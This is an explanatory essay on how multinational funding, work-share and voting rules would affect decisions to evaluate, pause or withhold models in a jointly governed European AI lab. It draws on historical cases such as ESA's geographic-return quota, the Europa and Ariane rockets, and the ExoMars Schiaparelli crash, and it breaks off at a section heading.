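# How multinational funding rules would shape safety decisions in a jointly governed AI lab

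## Funding rules, votes and safety decisions in a joint lab

Governments sometimes jointly fund projects that none of them could afford, or would want to run, alone. European countries have built rockets, aircraft and physics laboratories this way. Governments could also jointly own an advanced AI laboratory, and the rules attached to their funding would then help determine its safety decisions.

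Suppose seven states share such a lab, and it is training a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. Halfway through, a routine test unexpectedly shows that the model can already do most of the work of breaking into a hospital's computer network. The staff could carry on, stop and investigate, or carry on and settle later who may use the finished model. If the choice belongs to the seven governments, what happens to the training run while they argue matters at least as much as how they vote.

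In December 2026 seven European countries launched a joint lab, the European Future AI Initiative, with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

### Why paying states want something back

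A minister who sends €200 million to a laboratory abroad has to defend the spending at home. Contracts for local firms are a good defence, and so is a say in what the laboratory does. The European Space Agency says that states that pay into a programme expect a part in its work in proportion to their contribution.

Votes cause more trouble than contracts. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring quarrel in international organisations, in which rich states want more power because they pay more and poor states reply that sovereign states are equal. Each side needs the other to join, so they bargain. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, powerful states usually lead the founding and write legal safeguards into the founding contract to win over weaker states.

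*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes what large states would fear from an international agreement that enforced rules on AI through the chips themselves. If a supermajority of members could change those rules, a coalition might adopt one that throttles a single country's chips or models, out of political hostility or to force it to share its technology. A major state would therefore hold out for enough votes to block any change on its own. This prediction is based on incentives, not observed behavior. A country that supplied most of a joint lab's computing power would have much the same reason to worry.

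In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes surveyed the main voting systems and found every one unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this to an unsolved design problem rather than simply to selfish governments, because a good rule has to allow efficient decisions and also protect each member's legitimate interests. In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) compiled the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations and divided the problem into four aims: states want control over decisions, compliance with them, an organisation that responds when circumstances change, and the right members. A veto gives states control and makes joining attractive, but it tends to make the organisation less responsive, and a lab needs to respond quickly when a test goes badly.

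### Rules about work and money

A work-share quota gives each paying country a fixed part of the work, whoever would do it best. ESA's version goes by the name of geographic return, or *juste retour* in French. ESA tracks it with a number, the return coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of the value of all contracts ÷ country's share of all contributions

If a country pays 20% of ESA's budget and its firms win €170 million of the agency's €900 million in contracts, their share is 18.9%. Dividing 18.9 by 20 gives a coefficient of 0.94. The ideal value is 1 under the agency's founding treaty, the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005). To reach it, the country's firms would have needed €180 million in contracts, €10 million more than they won.

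ESA also weights each contract by its technological interest, so designing a guidance computer can count for more than pouring concrete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that €70 million of the country's contracts are routine work that counts at half value, and that the same weighting shrinks the total from €900 million to €800 million. The country now has €135 million of the weighted total, or 16.9%, and its coefficient drops to 0.84 even though its contracts are worth the same in euros. Governments bargaining under such a rule compete for technologically interesting work as well as for money.

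The Convention lets member states set a minimum coefficient of 0.8 or higher. In practice, all member states get between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. A country cannot use a surplus in one programme to make up for a shortfall in another. In its invitations to tender, ESA often names the countries whose companies may bid.

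The enforcement clause is the important one for safety. If a country looks likely to fall below the minimum, ESA's Director General must propose a remedy, and the need for that remedy takes precedence over the agency's rules for placing contracts. A contractor's nationality can therefore override the normal selection procedure when the two conflict. The treaty text doesn't show whether this has ever put a worse part into a rocket.

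A serious argument for the quota is that it gives governments a reason to contribute generously. ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, has called it "a very fundamental rule" that members strongly support. European Spaceflight says it can also complicate programmes, raising costs and tightening schedules. ESA acknowledges in *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* that it spends much time and effort on meeting the requirements while maintaining technical excellence. For a recent competition among new launch companies, ESA proposed a different approach, which it calls "fair contribution". Firms would form whatever teams they liked, and governments would then adjust their contributions to match the resulting contracts. This keeps money in proportion to work without fixing in advance who does what.

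Members can contribute in kind instead of in money, by providing finished parts or services such as reactor components or computing time. The governments behind the new European lab plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, according to the Élysée. GPUs are the chips on which developers train most AI models, and 100 million hours a year equals about 11,400 of them running day and night. A member that has paid cash cannot easily take it back, whereas a member that lends time on its supercomputer still owns the supercomputer.

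### Rules about votes

Under unanimity, a decision passes only if every voting member agrees. Consensus is slightly looser because a decision passes if no member formally objects, so a government with doubts can let it through by staying silent. One objection still blocks a decision, as in March 2011, when Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to block the alliance's planning for operations over Libya.

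Almost all international organisations have a voting rule in their charter, but many frequently decide by consensus instead, as Payton (2010) noted in a working paper for the European University Institute. A joint lab's charter might therefore be a poor guide to how its board usually makes decisions. The voting rule would matter in a dispute, because delegates know who would win if somebody called a vote.

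Under weighted voting, each member's vote counts in proportion to a set share, usually its share of the funding. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, uses this system. The European Union has 45% of the votes and the next largest members have about 10% each, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. But many ITER decisions require unanimity, and on those the European Union's vote counts the same as any other member's.

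ESA mixes the systems. Each member state has one vote in the Council, the agency's governing body, however much it pays. The Council must agree unanimously on the level of resources for the mandatory programmes over the next five years. A new phase of an optional programme, which states can decline to join, needs the support of two-thirds of the participating states, and those supporters must also supply two-thirds of the money. A member loses its vote if it owes more in overdue payments than its assessed contributions for the current year, unless two-thirds of the members accept that the delay was beyond its control.

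A national veto is one state's power to block a decision alone. Some vetoes rest on a written rule. Unanimity and consensus give every member a veto, while ESA's Convention gives a much narrower one to a firm's home country, which must agree before the agency can exclude that firm from a field of contracts on industrial-policy grounds. Other vetoes rest on control of something indispensable. The state hosting a joint facility can refuse a permit, and a country whose computers run the training can switch them off. These powers would not appear in a table of votes, and a state can use them without persuading anyone else.

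### Evaluating, pausing and withholding

A lab that gets a worrying result has three safety decisions to make, and they call on different resources.

Evaluating a model means testing it for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, during or after training. The lab needs people who know what to look for and have access to the current version of the model, as well as computing time that the training team would rather use itself. It must also decide beforehand which results count as bad, since seven delegations are unlikely to agree on that once a costly run depends on the answer. Because testing involves salaries and contracts, a work-share quota could apply to it too.

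A pause means stopping a training run, or not starting the next one, for a safety reason. This is technically fairly easy, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can resume from the latest one. The difficulty is that chips stand idle and competitors keep going. If members lend computing time by the month, the unused hours may lapse before anyone gives permission to resume. A pause therefore needs a person with the authority to order it, operators who will obey, and an agreed test for starting again, without which it can become a cancellation that nobody chose.

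Withholding a model means keeping it, or some of its abilities, from the public or from some members after training ends. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can run it, so the lab must control every copy. The lab can release a withheld model later but cannot undo the release.

Funding rules can make this control hard to keep. Under ESA's Convention, the agency discloses the technical data it owns to its member states, which may use them for their own purposes free of charge. A state that helped to fund a programme can also ask for the resulting products. These terms are reasonable for a weather satellite, but a lab that copied them might have to give its model weights to any funding government that asked. Keeping the weights secret would then depend on the least careful of the seven governments.

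### When the members fail to decide

The default outcome is whether work continues or stays stopped if the members fail to decide. It can matter more than the voting rule, because the same rule has opposite effects depending on which step needs the vote. If the seven states must decide unanimously, one reluctant state can block a release when releasing the model requires a vote, but it can keep training going when stopping requires one.

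| | One member is enough | All members must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting needs the vote (releasing a model, beginning the next run) | Work stays stopped until any one member approves it. The most eager member decides. | Work stays stopped until every member approves it. One member can keep the model locked up. |
| Stopping needs the vote (pausing a run, withdrawing a model) | Work goes on until any one member calls a halt. The most worried member decides. | Work goes on until every member agrees to halt. One member can keep the training going. |

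The most worried member can get its way in both the top-right and bottom-left boxes, but the two arrangements are not equally cautious because they produce different results when no member responds. If delegates are on holiday or waiting for instructions from their capitals, a release that needs seven approvals does not happen, while a training run that any one state could halt continues. A right to stop something therefore protects a member only if it knows about the problem and acts in time.

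Trade law provides an example of a changed default. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members adopted rulings in trade disputes by consensus, so the losing country could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization reversed this default in 1995, and a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Countries can still object, but one country can no longer block a ruling alone.

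Under ESA's rules for optional programmes, ending one takes the same double two-thirds majority as starting a new phase. If seven states paid equal amounts, that would mean five states. Three worried states could therefore refuse the next phase, but they would need two more to end the programme in the middle of a phase. Even if they refused, the states that wished to continue could arrange to do so among themselves. The objectors can be sure only of their own exit, which might do little to make a dangerous model safer.

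A lab could use this structure on purpose by dividing a training run into stages and requiring approval before each one. It would then need a decision to continue the run rather than a decision to stop it, so the run would pause if no decision was made. Engineers use the term hold point for a step that may not begin until a named authority has approved it. But if a corrected version of a faulty model also counts as a release that needs approval, a single veto could keep the faulty version in use.

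### Evidence from other joint projects

No jointly governed frontier AI lab has a record to examine, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The closest comparisons are European launchers from the Europa rocket to Ariane 6, the ExoMars mission, the Airbus A380 airliner and A400M military transport, the ITER fusion reactor, and the Eurofighter combat jet. In each case, several countries shared the cost or the work, national shares or national consent shaped what engineers and managers could do, and enough records survive to trace particular decisions.

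That last condition biases the selection toward projects that went wrong, because they attract inquiries and audits, while a quota that did no harm leaves few records. The cases can show how a funding rule damaged or delayed a technical decision, and sometimes how it protected one, but not how often either happens. There are also too few of them to separate the effect of a voting rule from that of a tight budget, a poor manager or a war.

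These cases all concern hardware. A wing comes out of one factory, and a government can hold it at the border. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them to another country in an afternoon, so an export veto gives a government much more control over fighter jets than it would over software. Work on a model also divides differently, because seven countries can each build a section of an aircraft but cannot each train a seventh of a model and combine the parts at the end.

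Most of these fields also move slowly. A new launcher takes most of a decade to develop, and ITER has taken several decades. A frontier training run takes months. A council that needs a year to reach a decision can still influence a rocket's development, but a training run would be over before the council decided.

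## European launchers, from the Europa rocket to Ariane 6

Europe's governments have twice set up an organisation to build rockets together. The first, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), spent about a decade on the Europa rocket and never put a satellite into orbit. Its successor, the European Space Agency (ESA), has flown the Ariane family since 1979. Both gave the countries that funded them a share of the work, but ELDO's headquarters had almost no authority over the finished vehicle, while Ariane's managers had a good deal. Comparing the two is a rough way to separate the effects of dividing work from the effects of dividing control.

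### Europa, a rocket in national pieces

Europa began as a way to reuse a British missile. In April 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a liquid-fuelled nuclear missile on which it had spent about £65 million, because newer solid-fuelled missiles could launch much faster. According to *The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993), British ministers then offered the missile to other European governments as the first stage of a satellite launcher. They hoped the offer would help Britain into the Common Market. France wanted rocket technology that it could also use for its nuclear force. West Germany, which a 1954 treaty barred from building rockets of its own, was keen on the third stage because it required the most advanced technology.

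| Country | Part of the programme |
|---|---|
| Britain | First stage (Blue Streak) |
| France | Second stage (Coralie) |
| West Germany | Third stage (Astris) |
| Italy | Test satellites |
| Belgium | Ground guidance stations |
| Netherlands | Long-range telemetry links |
| Australia | Launch site at Woomera |

Countries' contributions were already linked to the work they would receive. Britain offered to pay a third of the cost, more than the quarter implied by the size of its economy, because about 55% of the budget would go on Blue Streak and most of that would be spent in Britain. After several countries dropped out, Britain's share rose to almost 39%.

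Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped found CERN, warned in 1961 that three stages and a satellite from four countries would be hard to match, and that disputes would follow when they did not fit. He was not neutral, since he and his colleagues preferred an Italian programme run with NASA, but his prediction was specific and he made it before the governments had signed anything.

The ELDO convention let any government with a share of the work award the contracts itself, under its own procedures, and charge them to the organisation. ELDO's secretariat could also award contracts, but only if the government whose territory the work would be done in agreed. Hermann Bondi, who ran ESRO, the sister organisation for space science, later called ELDO "a central organization without finance or management powers".

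This arrangement began as a stopgap. Britain and France had contracts running before the treaty existed, and they had to keep paying their engineers while parliaments ratified it. The convention then made the arrangement a permanent rule, though nobody had chosen it as the best way to build a rocket. A joint AI lab could end up in the same position if its members buy computing time through their national agencies before they write its charter.

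### Eleven launches and a review

ELDO launched eleven rockets between June 1964 and November 1971. Four launches succeeded, all of them tests of Blue Streak without working upper stages. The first attempt with three live stages came in November 1968. Krige and Russo (2000) recount in *A History of the European Space Agency* that the British and French stages worked, but the German third stage stopped five seconds after ignition, apparently because of a large helium leak combined with strong vibrations. In July 1969 the third stage did not start. In June 1970 it worked, but the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite, failed to separate.

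ELDO's managers insisted that the 1968 flight had met many of its objectives. General Robert Aubinière, president of the ELDO Council, told ministers that the flight's "success" should reassure any delegation that doubted ELDO's technical ability. Krige and Russo think his claim reflected his anger more than the state of the rocket. Britain and Italy had drawn the opposite conclusion from the flight and refused to vote for the 1969 budget.

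Work continued by default after the refusal, because ELDO's rule of "provisional twelfths" released money one month at a time until members agreed on a budget. Four months later, ministers settled the dispute by changing each country's share of the cost. This made the project cheaper for Britain and Italy, which had doubted it was worth the money, but it did not make the third stage any more reliable.

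On 5 November 1971 a larger version, Europa II, took off from French Guiana. It flew normally for 130 seconds before several things went wrong at once, including a failure of the guidance computer. The rocket leaned over and broke up 20 seconds later. According to *Europa 2*, an account by the French space agency CNES, the investigation traced the loss to a malfunction in the inertial measurement unit, which senses a rocket's motion.

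ELDO's Council asked for a review of the management as well as the technical causes, and gave the job to Aubinière, who by then headed CNES and was about to become ELDO's Secretary General. In his commission's report of May 1972, he no longer described anything as a success.

The commission identified the secretariat's limited technical authority as the main problem and traced it to the founding governments' demand that national agencies place the contracts. Nobody at ELDO had overall responsibility for integrating the vehicle. Contracts lacked complete specifications, and some of the most basic technical documents did not exist. The secretariat's own muddled chain of command had made matters worse. Companies tended to treat its staff as bureaucrats rather than as engineers whose instructions mattered.

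One firm, MBB, made the upper part of the electrical system in Europa's third stage, and another, ERNO, made the lower part. Where the two met, the commission found that the wiring followed "none of the elementary rules" for keeping weak signals apart from strong ones and from the power supply, or for screening and earthing. Neither firm took responsibility, nor did ASAT, the company in charge of the stage. The commission thought that simple faults of this kind had probably stopped the computer. The computer was a prototype from the development of the Jaguar fighter, and no other project was using it operationally.

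MBB, ERNO and ASAT were all German, so the worst interface the commission described lay inside a single country's stage, and splitting the rocket between nations cannot be the whole explanation. Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang* describes a second problem that did cross a border. The British company Marconi supplied guidance, control and telemetry units without further information, and the German team that mounted them in its stage did not know how they worked. Both problems needed the same remedy, an engineer with the authority to demand documents from either side and to refuse a part that came without them.

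Aubinière's commission declared the rocket "unflightworthy" in its current form but thought it could be fixed. It wanted the secretariat to become a central technical authority that could impose its wishes on contractors. The commission thought the next launch could take place in the summer of 1973 with this change and another 21 to 27 million accounting units, or about £9 million to £11 million at the rate ELDO had used in 1968.

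The Council could not decide. Over the following months, Germany became unwilling to commit funds for more than a month at a time, Belgium argued about its rate of contribution, and France tried to piece together enough funding. On 27 April 1973, more than ten months after the Council received the review, France and Germany agreed to end the programme, with the next rocket already on its way to French Guiana. The programme ended for lack of money, without a vote declaring the rocket unsafe.

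Bad management alone does not explain the end of ELDO. Krige and Russo (1994) point to other causes in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, an earlier set of essays. France had decided to lead a launcher of its own, the United States had withdrawn an offer to build a space vehicle with ELDO, and Britain wanted a single European agency. The review is strong evidence about why Europa failed to fly, but much weaker evidence about why governments stopped paying for it.

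### What ESA changed and what it kept

France made the decisive offer in December 1972. It would pay most of the cost of a new rocket, later named Ariane, and bear the development risk. In return, CNES would run the project, and a French prime contractor would choose its foreign partners considering cost, schedule and quality, which ELDO's managers had not been free to do.

The final deal tied funding to contracts and other programmes. France agreed to pay 62.5% of the cost, and Britain agreed to add £4 million, about 1.8%. In return, British firms would receive the contract for the inertial guidance system, and France would contribute to a British maritime satellite. Ministers finished the deal at 5 a.m. on 1 August 1973, with a budget line for "Italy and others" because Italy had not yet decided. Governments were still using guidance contracts to offset national contributions almost 21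 months after Europa's guidance had failed.

Ariane became the working satellite launcher that Europa was meant to be. Countries still shared the work, but one agency now managed the whole project. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that change, because by then France also had years of national rocket experience and a financial stake large enough to keep it in the project. Still, it suggests that a project can survive a work-share quota when someone has authority over all the parts.

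The treaty behind ESA moved some of that authority into the organisation. The consolidated Convention published by ESA (2010) makes the Director General the chief executive, who must take all measures necessary to manage the agency and carry out its programmes within the Council's directives. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. ESA also places its own contracts. Under these rules, on paper at least, an engineer there can reject a component without permission from the country that made it.

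Votes remain with the states, one each, and the majority required depends on the subject.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Five-year funding for mandatory activities; new members; cooperation with outside governments; new aims for industrial policy | All member states |
| General budget; staff and financial rules; appointing or removing the Director General; expelling a member that breaks its obligations | Two-thirds of all member states |
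| Accepting a new optional programme | Majority of all member states |
| Annual budget of an optional programme | Two-thirds of the states taking part |
| Matters with no special rule | Simple majority of states present and voting |

Most rocket development at ESA takes place in optional programmes. A country that stays out of one can help decide whether ESA accepts it, but cannot vote afterwards on matters that concern only that programme. This stops a government with no money at stake from blocking the others, but it also leaves a worried neighbour with no vote on how the programme runs.

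The unanimous vote on funding gives a single state more leverage than the table suggests. ESRO had a similar combination of rules, and France used it in November 1970. The other members could impose the 1971 budget on France by a two-thirds majority, but France threatened to veto the next three-year spending limit, which required unanimity, if they did. Krige and Russo record that it later threatened to leave altogether. The settlement set annual science spending at essentially the French figure of 27 million accounting units, although most delegations had considered 35 million the minimum for a viable programme. If a joint AI lab needed every member's consent for next year's funding, a state that lost a majority vote on a pause could likewise threaten to withhold its consent.

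ESA's industrial policy contains a similar tension. Article VII of the Convention requires the agency to meet its programmes' needs cost-effectively, make European industry more competitive, and ensure that all members participate equitably given what they pay. The agency must also use free competitive bidding, except where that would be incompatible with its other industrial aims, which include geographic return.

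Another article requires ESA to prefer European launchers for its own missions unless they present an "unreasonable disadvantage" in cost, reliability or suitability. A mission team can therefore cite poor reliability as a legal argument for using a non-European launcher. But if the states paying for a mission want to change launchers after approval, the Council must decide under the same voting rules that applied to the original choice, so engineers can only recommend the change.

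### Ariane 6 and the price of the quota

Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, about four years later than planned. ArianeGroup, a Franco-German company, assembles its main stage near Paris and its upper stage in Bremen. The rocket's boosters use a solid-fuel motor, the P120C, that also serves as the first stage of the smaller, Italian-led Vega C. As with Europa, the main and upper stages come from different countries, but a single company is now responsible for both.

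Ariane 6 and Vega C share the P120C motor, which gives firms in several countries a stake in both rockets, spreads the development cost, and lets factories make more copies of the same part. The choice was partly political, but it also had good engineering reasons, so the shared motor does not prove that the quota determined the design. A serious defect in the P120C could ground both of Europe's main launchers at once.

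Geographic return still matters after the design is finished, because governments keep paying. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), which records ministers' pledges from that November, has separate funding lines for adapting Ariane 6, adapting Vega C, adapting the P120C and supporting the rockets in service. Each line has its own set of contributing states.

Splitting the money this way makes a work-share quota harder to satisfy. Suppose a country pays 10% of a €100 million programme. Its firms need about €10 million of work, which managers can look for anywhere in the rocket. If ESA divides the same programme into five lines of €20 million and balances each separately, the country needs about €2 million of work in every line, even where its industry has nothing good to offer. A manager might then have to split a sensible contract in two or bring in a supplier that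 must learn the job. Changing suppliers later is also difficult, because a new supplier's parts must be tested before they fly.

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made the general case against the rule in a report for the European Union. According to European Spaceflight's summary, he argued that the rigid allocation of contracts made the industry less efficient and less inventive, and left Europe slow to adapt as the launch market changed. Critics of the rule often cite the delays to Ariane 6.

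The rule's effect on cost and schedule is harder to measure. When ESA limits a competition to firms from certain countries, firms elsewhere never bid, so nobody knows how much cheaper or better their offers would have been. New rockets are also often late for reasons unrelated to geography, and ESA itself mentions optimism bias, the habit of promising unrealistic schedules, in its reform plans. The quota probably delayed Ariane 6 and made it more expensive, but any estimate of its share of the four-year delay would be a guess.

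### Three lost rockets and what investigators blamed

Accident inquiries are a natural place to look for evidence that work-share made European rockets less safe. None of the inquiries into three losses under ESA blamed geographic return.

The first Ariane 5, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch in June 1996. It carried a guidance unit from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number in the unit's software grew too large for the space reserved for it. The unit shut down, and so did its backup, which ran the same software. Furniss reported that nobody had tested the unit for Ariane 5, and that the failure destroyed four science satellites worth more than $500 million.

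The inquiry board found that the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the guidance unit. A realistic test would have exposed the mistake. The board also recommended closer engineering cooperation between the partners, with clear authority and responsibility and simple interfaces, which is similar to what Aubinière's commission had asked for 24 years earlier. The board criticised how the partners worked together, but did not say that any of them had received a contract because of its nationality.

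ESA's science programme was one of the rocket's customers. Its head, Roger Bonnet, said his side had "lost faith in the Ariane 5" and would not launch on it again unless managers corrected the processes the board had criticised. A customer who can withhold something valuable may have more influence over a technical fix than a delegate with one vote among many.

Vega flight VV17 failed in November 2020. According to ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17*, the first three stages worked normally, but the rocket lost control after the fourth ignited, eight minutes into the flight. Investigators traced the fault to the assembly of the system that steers the fourth-stage engine. Agence Europe's *Vega failure, board of inquiry advises strengthening inspections and tests* (2020) reports that technicians had routed cables badly and connected them incorrectly, so a command to steer one way moved the engine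 the other way. The published cause was poor assembly that inspections missed, which can also happen in a factory with one owner in one country.

The third case is Vega C flight VV22, lost in December 2022. Its second-stage motor lost pressure because a carbon part in the nozzle throat eroded too quickly. The inquiry commission thought the material was probably not uniform, and found that the acceptance tests were too weak to show that the part was fit to fly. Avio, the Italian company that builds the rocket, had bought the part in Ukraine. Ukraine was not an ESA member, so buying there did not raise any member's return coefficient, and the quota cannot have favoured this supplier.

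These findings are evidence against the claim that work-share directly causes rocket failures, but weaker evidence against an indirect effect. Accident investigators usually start with the broken part and work backwards, and they may stop at a missing test without asking why the industrial structure made that test easy to miss. ELDO's Council explicitly told Aubinière to examine the project's management, and he found a great deal wrong with it. An inquiry with a narrower brief could miss the same kind of problem.

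The rocket cases best support the reading that unclear authority over interfaces is dangerous, and that dividing work between countries creates more interfaces to manage. In a joint AI lab, the equivalent of flight 501 would be one national team assuming that another had tested a model for a dangerous ability. This is a prediction from those cases, and software teams inside a single company can also make the same mistake.

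### The argument over reform

History supports the case for geographic return, because some governments threatened to leave or withdrew when contracts went elsewhere. In the mid-1960s France was receiving about twice its proportional share of ESRO's technically interesting contracts, while Spain and Denmark received between 30% and 40% of theirs. According to Krige and Russo, Spain threatened to leave in 1968, and Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites in which its industry had little part. Denmark threatened to leave in 1970 and withdrew at the end of 1971, though it later signed the ESA Convention.

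ESRO's answer was fairly mild. It encouraged firms to form international teams, and told them that if competing bids were equal "or roughly equal", the contract would go to the team that best improved the balance between countries. This rule costs little if "roughly" covers a small difference in price, but it becomes a safety issue if managers stretch the word to cover a real difference in quality.

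Recent pledges fit the idea that states pay for what benefits them, although they don't prove that ESA's geographic-return quota is the reason. Governments subscribed €22.3 billion at the November 2025 ministerial meeting, 31% more than in 2022 (Aschbacher, 2025, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*). ESA sought €100 million for a first phase of work on Earth observation for crises and received €166.63 million, a third of it from Poland. Spain alone paid the full €325 million for another part of the same initiative. Space exploration, however, fell €797 million short of its €3.77 billion target. Security worries probably explain some of the enthusiasm, so the total is poor evidence about what would happen if ESA dropped geographic return.

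Opponents, among them French ministers, answer that a rule designed to build up national industries is a bad way to compete with companies that choose suppliers on price and performance. France made much the same argument in 1972, when it wanted Ariane's prime contractor to pick its own partners. When France also pushed in that period to cut ESRO's shared research into space technology, Sweden protested that the research was the only way for a small country without a big national programme to gain the skills to take part later. The same concern applies to contracts, because if they always go to the most experienced firm, the same few countries will tend to keep winning them.

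The ESA Convention makes outright abolition of the quota unlikely. Equitable participation is in the main treaty, which can be amended only if every member's government agrees. The detailed guarantees are in an annex that the Council can change only by unanimous vote. Any one of ESA's 23 member states can therefore block the quota's abolition. The Council can adopt or change the more detailed rules under the annex by a two-thirds majority, which leaves some room for reform.

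ESA has looked for changes within those limits. A working group of industry, government and agency representatives reported in December 2024. According to European Spaceflight, the group advised ESA to keep the principle but apply it more simply, balance fewer separate lines, and make more use of broad programmes in which managers can move work around. This would ease the problem of finding €2 million of work in every part of a rocket.

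The European Launcher Challenge, ESA's programme to support new rocket companies, goes further. Under its "fair contribution" approach, companies first decide how to divide the work, and governments then adjust their funding.

Suppose three countries offer €50 million, €30 million and €20 million towards a rocket, and the best team of companies would spend €60 million, €10 million and €30 million in those countries. Either geographic return or fair contribution would bring every country's coefficient to 1. Geographic return would move €20 million of work to the second country, away from the firms that the team preferred. Fair contribution would keep the team as it is and have the first and third countries each pay €10 million more, and the second €20 million less.

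The new order is better for safety in one respect, because engineers choose a supplier before anyone checks which country it comes from. But if the third country refuses to contribute the extra €10 million, the project will be short of money after the team has already planned the work. Companies will anticipate this, and a cautious one may choose partners in countries whose finance ministries seem generous, which would bring the quota back informally.

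Ministers funded the Launcher Challenge as an optional programme in November 2025. They had also been due to vote on a revised geographic-return policy at that meeting, but when Aschbacher wrote about the outcome on 9 December, he described the update to ESA's procurement and return rules as still to come. He also described a new Independent Project Management Authority inside ESA, which checks whether projects follow management rules, monitors their resources and tries to reduce risks such as over-optimistic planning. It resembles the central oversight that ELDO lacked, though he does not mention any power to stop a project.

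## ExoMars, a joint mission postponed twice

The rocket programmes repeatedly ran into trouble because nobody had the authority to reject a bad part. The partners in ExoMars, a programme to search for signs of past life on Mars, faced a bigger decision about whether to stop a nearly finished mission they had already paid for. They postponed it in March 2020 because tests were unfinished, and ESA suspended it in March 2022 because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

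ExoMars is the closest case in spaceflight to pausing an AI training run, although a launch has to be approved before it happens, while a training run is already under way when someone asks for a pause.

### Who built what

NASA committed to the mission in 2009 and pulled out in 2012 because of budget cuts, according to SpaceNews (2020). ESA went ahead with the Russian space agency, Roscosmos. The first launch, in March 2016, carried an orbiter and a small test lander called Schiaparelli. The second was to carry a European rover, Rosalind Franklin, which can drill two metres below the surface.

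For the rover mission, Russia would provide the Proton rocket and the landing platform, while ESA would provide the rover and the module to carry everything to Mars. The two sides shared the descent module, the capsule that would take the rover through the atmosphere. Lavochkin, a Russian company, was responsible for the capsule, but Thales Alenia Space Italy was responsible for its computer, guidance software, radar, motion sensor and parachutes. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of ESA's inquiry into the Schiaparelli landing, called this arrangement "particularly complex" and strongly recommended a single engineering team from both companies, responsible for the whole system. Aubinière's commission had wanted much the same for the Europa rocket 45 years earlier.

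The Russian lander also affected the European parachutes. François Spoto, ESA's ExoMars programme manager, told SpaceNews that more powerful braking engines on the lander could have let the mission use one main parachute instead of two. A single builder might have chosen the same engines, so the example doesn't show that dividing the work made the design worse.

Delays are expensive because Earth and Mars line up for a launch only about every 26 months, and each window lasts a few weeks at most. If engineers need one more month, the launch slips by more than two years. Meanwhile, someone has to pay to store the rover in a clean room, so that microbes from Earth don't contaminate it, and to keep enough of the team together to launch it.

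| Planned launch | When it was called off | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | May 2016 | Heads of ESA and Roscosmos | Late industrial work and instruments |
| July 2020 | 12 March 2020 | Heads of ESA and Roscosmos | Unfinished tests |
| September 2022 | 17 March 2022 | ESA Council | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

The 2016 decision to postpone was fairly routine. A joint team spent several months looking for ways to recover the lost time, and a joint steering board then recommended a 2020 launch, according to ESA's *Second ExoMars mission moves to next launch opportunity in 2020* (2016).

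### The Schiaparelli crash

ESA wanted Schiaparelli to demonstrate a landing before the rover attempted one. On 19 October 2016 it entered the Martian atmosphere and opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound. The craft then swung much harder than its designers had predicted.

When the craft turned faster than its motion sensor could measure, the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the guidance software calculated the craft's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could measure, when in fact it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

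The computer needed that orientation to work out its height from the radar. In simplified form:

height = distance measured by radar × cosine of the craft's angle from the vertical

If the craft hangs almost straight down, the cosine of its tilt is close to 1, and the height is about the same as the distance. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km would give a height of −3.9 km, which is below the ground.

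The software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the craft could not land without it. It combined the good radar reading with the bad orientation and calculated a negative height, which no check ruled out. Schiaparelli released its parachute and fired its engines for 3 seconds instead of 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) describes. It then fell 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

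The inquiry was not as independent or external as ESA said. Toni Tolker-Nielsen, the agency's own Inspector General, chaired it, and five of the eleven board members worked for ESA or had retired from it. The others came from NASA, the French and German space agencies, and universities, and the board's report was blunt despite its ties to ESA.

Engineers had believed the warning flag lasted 15 milliseconds. Nobody recorded the true figure when accepting the sensor from its supplier, or tested afterwards how the sensor behaved beyond its range. The prime contractor had also written its own mathematical model of the sensor for simulations. The board thought the supplier should write such a model, and must at least check it.

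The parachute simulations were too optimistic as well. One run before the flight had produced a rotation of more than 150 degrees per second, but nobody followed up with a worst-case analysis. NASA's more detailed model later produced many cases beyond the sensor's limit. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the board concluded that the test would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

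Tolker-Nielsen also reported that the project was constantly short of funds, so partway through it replaced duplicate electronics with a single set. Pressure to meet the 2016 launch window then "opened the door for undue shortcuts" in how the craft handled faults. The board warned that teams tend to keep Mars launch dates "at all costs". The board did not attribute the funding shortage to ESA's voting rules or to geographic return, and nothing in its report supports doing so.

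If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the board thought nobody would then have found the other faults. Similarly, if a model caused no trouble after release, a joint AI lab might credit its tests when it had simply been lucky.

### March 2020: tests that would not fit

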